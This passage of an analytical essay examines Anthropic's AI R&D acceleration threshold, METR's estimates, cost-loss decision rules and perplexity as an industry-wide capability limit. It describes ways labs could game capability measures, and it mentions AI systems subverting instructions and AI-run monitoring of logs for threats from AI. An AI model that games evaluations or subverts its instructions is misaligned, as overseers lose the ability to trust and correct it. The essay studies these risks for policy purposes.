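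According to the footnotes, doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate, and extended progress has to cover at least three model generations. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' assessment alongside this policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's estimates are right at the threshold if the baseline is the old pace and "expect" means more likely than not.

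A stricter reading takes "the rate we'd expect" to be Anthropic's pace without AI, which METR's best guess puts at about 1.2 times its old pace. The company would then have to reach 2.4 times its old pace, and the lognormal curve gives only a 7% chance that it has. On this reading, the first condition alone would ensure that AI had caused the doubling, and the second would be nearly redundant. Cotra's reading is therefore more natural, but the policy should specify which one applies.

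Anthropic's position changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. In the version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in the third version of the filing, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

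Zinner points out that these statements are compatible because the card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company is heading. Acting on expectations also makes sense when scores lag behind the research that produced them. But the filing doesn't specify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects or the date, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, so outsiders can't test this determination as they could an observed trend.

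Anthropic's August risk report shows the problem with publishing only whether an estimate is above or below a threshold. If the private estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain as METR's own, there was a 46% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

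Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR warned that Anthropic was watching for the wrong event and had overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. METR also found that the summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and it asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

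The criticism has held up well. Six months later, METR attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up to AI that was mainly assisting people. A model can speed up every researcher without being able to replace any of them, so evidence against full automation is only weak evidence against acceleration.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a plan but does not commit it to pausing. The company intends to attempt unconventional security research, to log all critical AI development activity, and to use AI to search the logs for threats from people and AI systems. It also plans to assess alignment systematically and to have internal testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

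These measures differ greatly in cost, so under the cost-loss rule they should not all have the same trigger. Logging is worth starting at a probability far below one half, and security projects that take a year have to begin a year before anyone needs them. According to the policy, it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for less demanding versions of the measures. Anthropic's experience in November is a good argument for doing so.

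### Pacing progress by perplexity

Anthropic's threshold applies to one company and depends on that company's own index. A limit on the capability of every laboratory's models would need a measure that all of them could calculate. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

The text has N tokens (words or parts of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token from the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

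Perplexity avoids several of the problems with time horizons and benchmark indexes. It needs no human timings, and a test on millions of tokens has very little sampling error, so even small changes are easy to detect. Laboratories can also predict it before a training run. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute and data.

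But a good measure can become unreliable once it is used as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Perplexity has tracked capability largely because larger training runs improved both. A laboratory that has reached a perplexity limit can stop improving text prediction and put its compute into reinforcement learning, which makes a model better at solving problems without necessarily making it better at predicting text. Capability can then keep rising while perplexity stays within the limit, so the limit no longer restrains capability. The reasoning models of 2024 owe much of their lead to this kind of training, so a perplexity limit set before they arrived could have missed much of the progress that followed.

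Cheating would be easy too. A laboratory could mix 10% random guessing into each of its model's predictions. This would raise the measured perplexity by up to 11%, making the model look less capable, without changing the order in which it ranks possible answers. Even honest laboratories can get different figures for equally good predictions, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models give a passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −600, one that divides it into 250 tokens has a perplexity of 11 and one that divides it into 200 has 20. Inspectors could fix this by calculating the average per character and running the tests themselves on secret text.

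A limit defined by comparison with people would be harder to make workable. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small versions of GPT-3. By this measure, AI passed human ability years ago, with models that could do very little useful work.

Anthropic's measure has similar weaknesses. The AECI rests mostly on internal benchmarks that the company chooses, and a company that would be worse off if the ratio reached 2 has a reason to prefer the version that gives 1.9. Using several measures helps because a laboratory would have to distort all of them at once. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to compute instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Chan and colleagues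 consider none of these reliable alone, but think some combinations would be worrying, such as more use of AI for high-stakes decisions together with more defects in the AI's work.

### Who has to prove what

With uncertainty as large as METR's, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Showing with 95% confidence that the pace has doubled would require an estimate of at least 2.6, and showing that it has not would require one below about 1.54. METR's estimate of 1.9 and Anthropic's private estimate of 1.97 are both between those thresholds, so whichever side has to prove its case can't do so at that confidence level.

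At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that neither outsiders nor malicious employees could use their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. But Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

People who favor acting on early signals point out that the outlook can change quickly. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's assessment was the largest single influence. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project now want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If that is roughly right and the loss would be permanent,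 waiting for a conventional level of proof is a poor policy. At a C/L of 0.2, an alarm raised just above the cut-off will be false almost four times out of five, but raising it is still the right decision.

Mowshowitz, who shares their concern, thinks many forecasters reacted too strongly to one set of points on the AECI chart after reacting too little to earlier evidence. He advises planning both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving by then, since a plan that works in only one case is a bad plan.

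People who fear false alarms have a good argument too, which the simple rule leaves out. A false alarm costs more than the precaution itself if it makes people ignore the next warning or leaves a bad law in force. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty responses, such as restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce. If a false alarm adds a cost F, acting pays when

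p > (C + F)/(L + F)

With C at 20 and L at 100, an F of 20 raises the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.33, and an F of 30 raises it to 0.38. At a cut-off of 0.38, METR's estimate no longer justifies even the cheaper precaution. Nobody has measured F for AI, but it is probably small for better logging and large for an international ban.

Even if human extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the rule doesn't justify every precaution at any probability, because L is only the loss that the precaution would prevent. A company that pauses alone may prevent very little if its rivals carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February for dropping its pledge to stop training at a fixed threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The same reasoning favours a joint slowdown, which would prevent much more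 of the loss. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for one, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express. More data on the pace of progress would change p, but much of this disagreement is about C and L.
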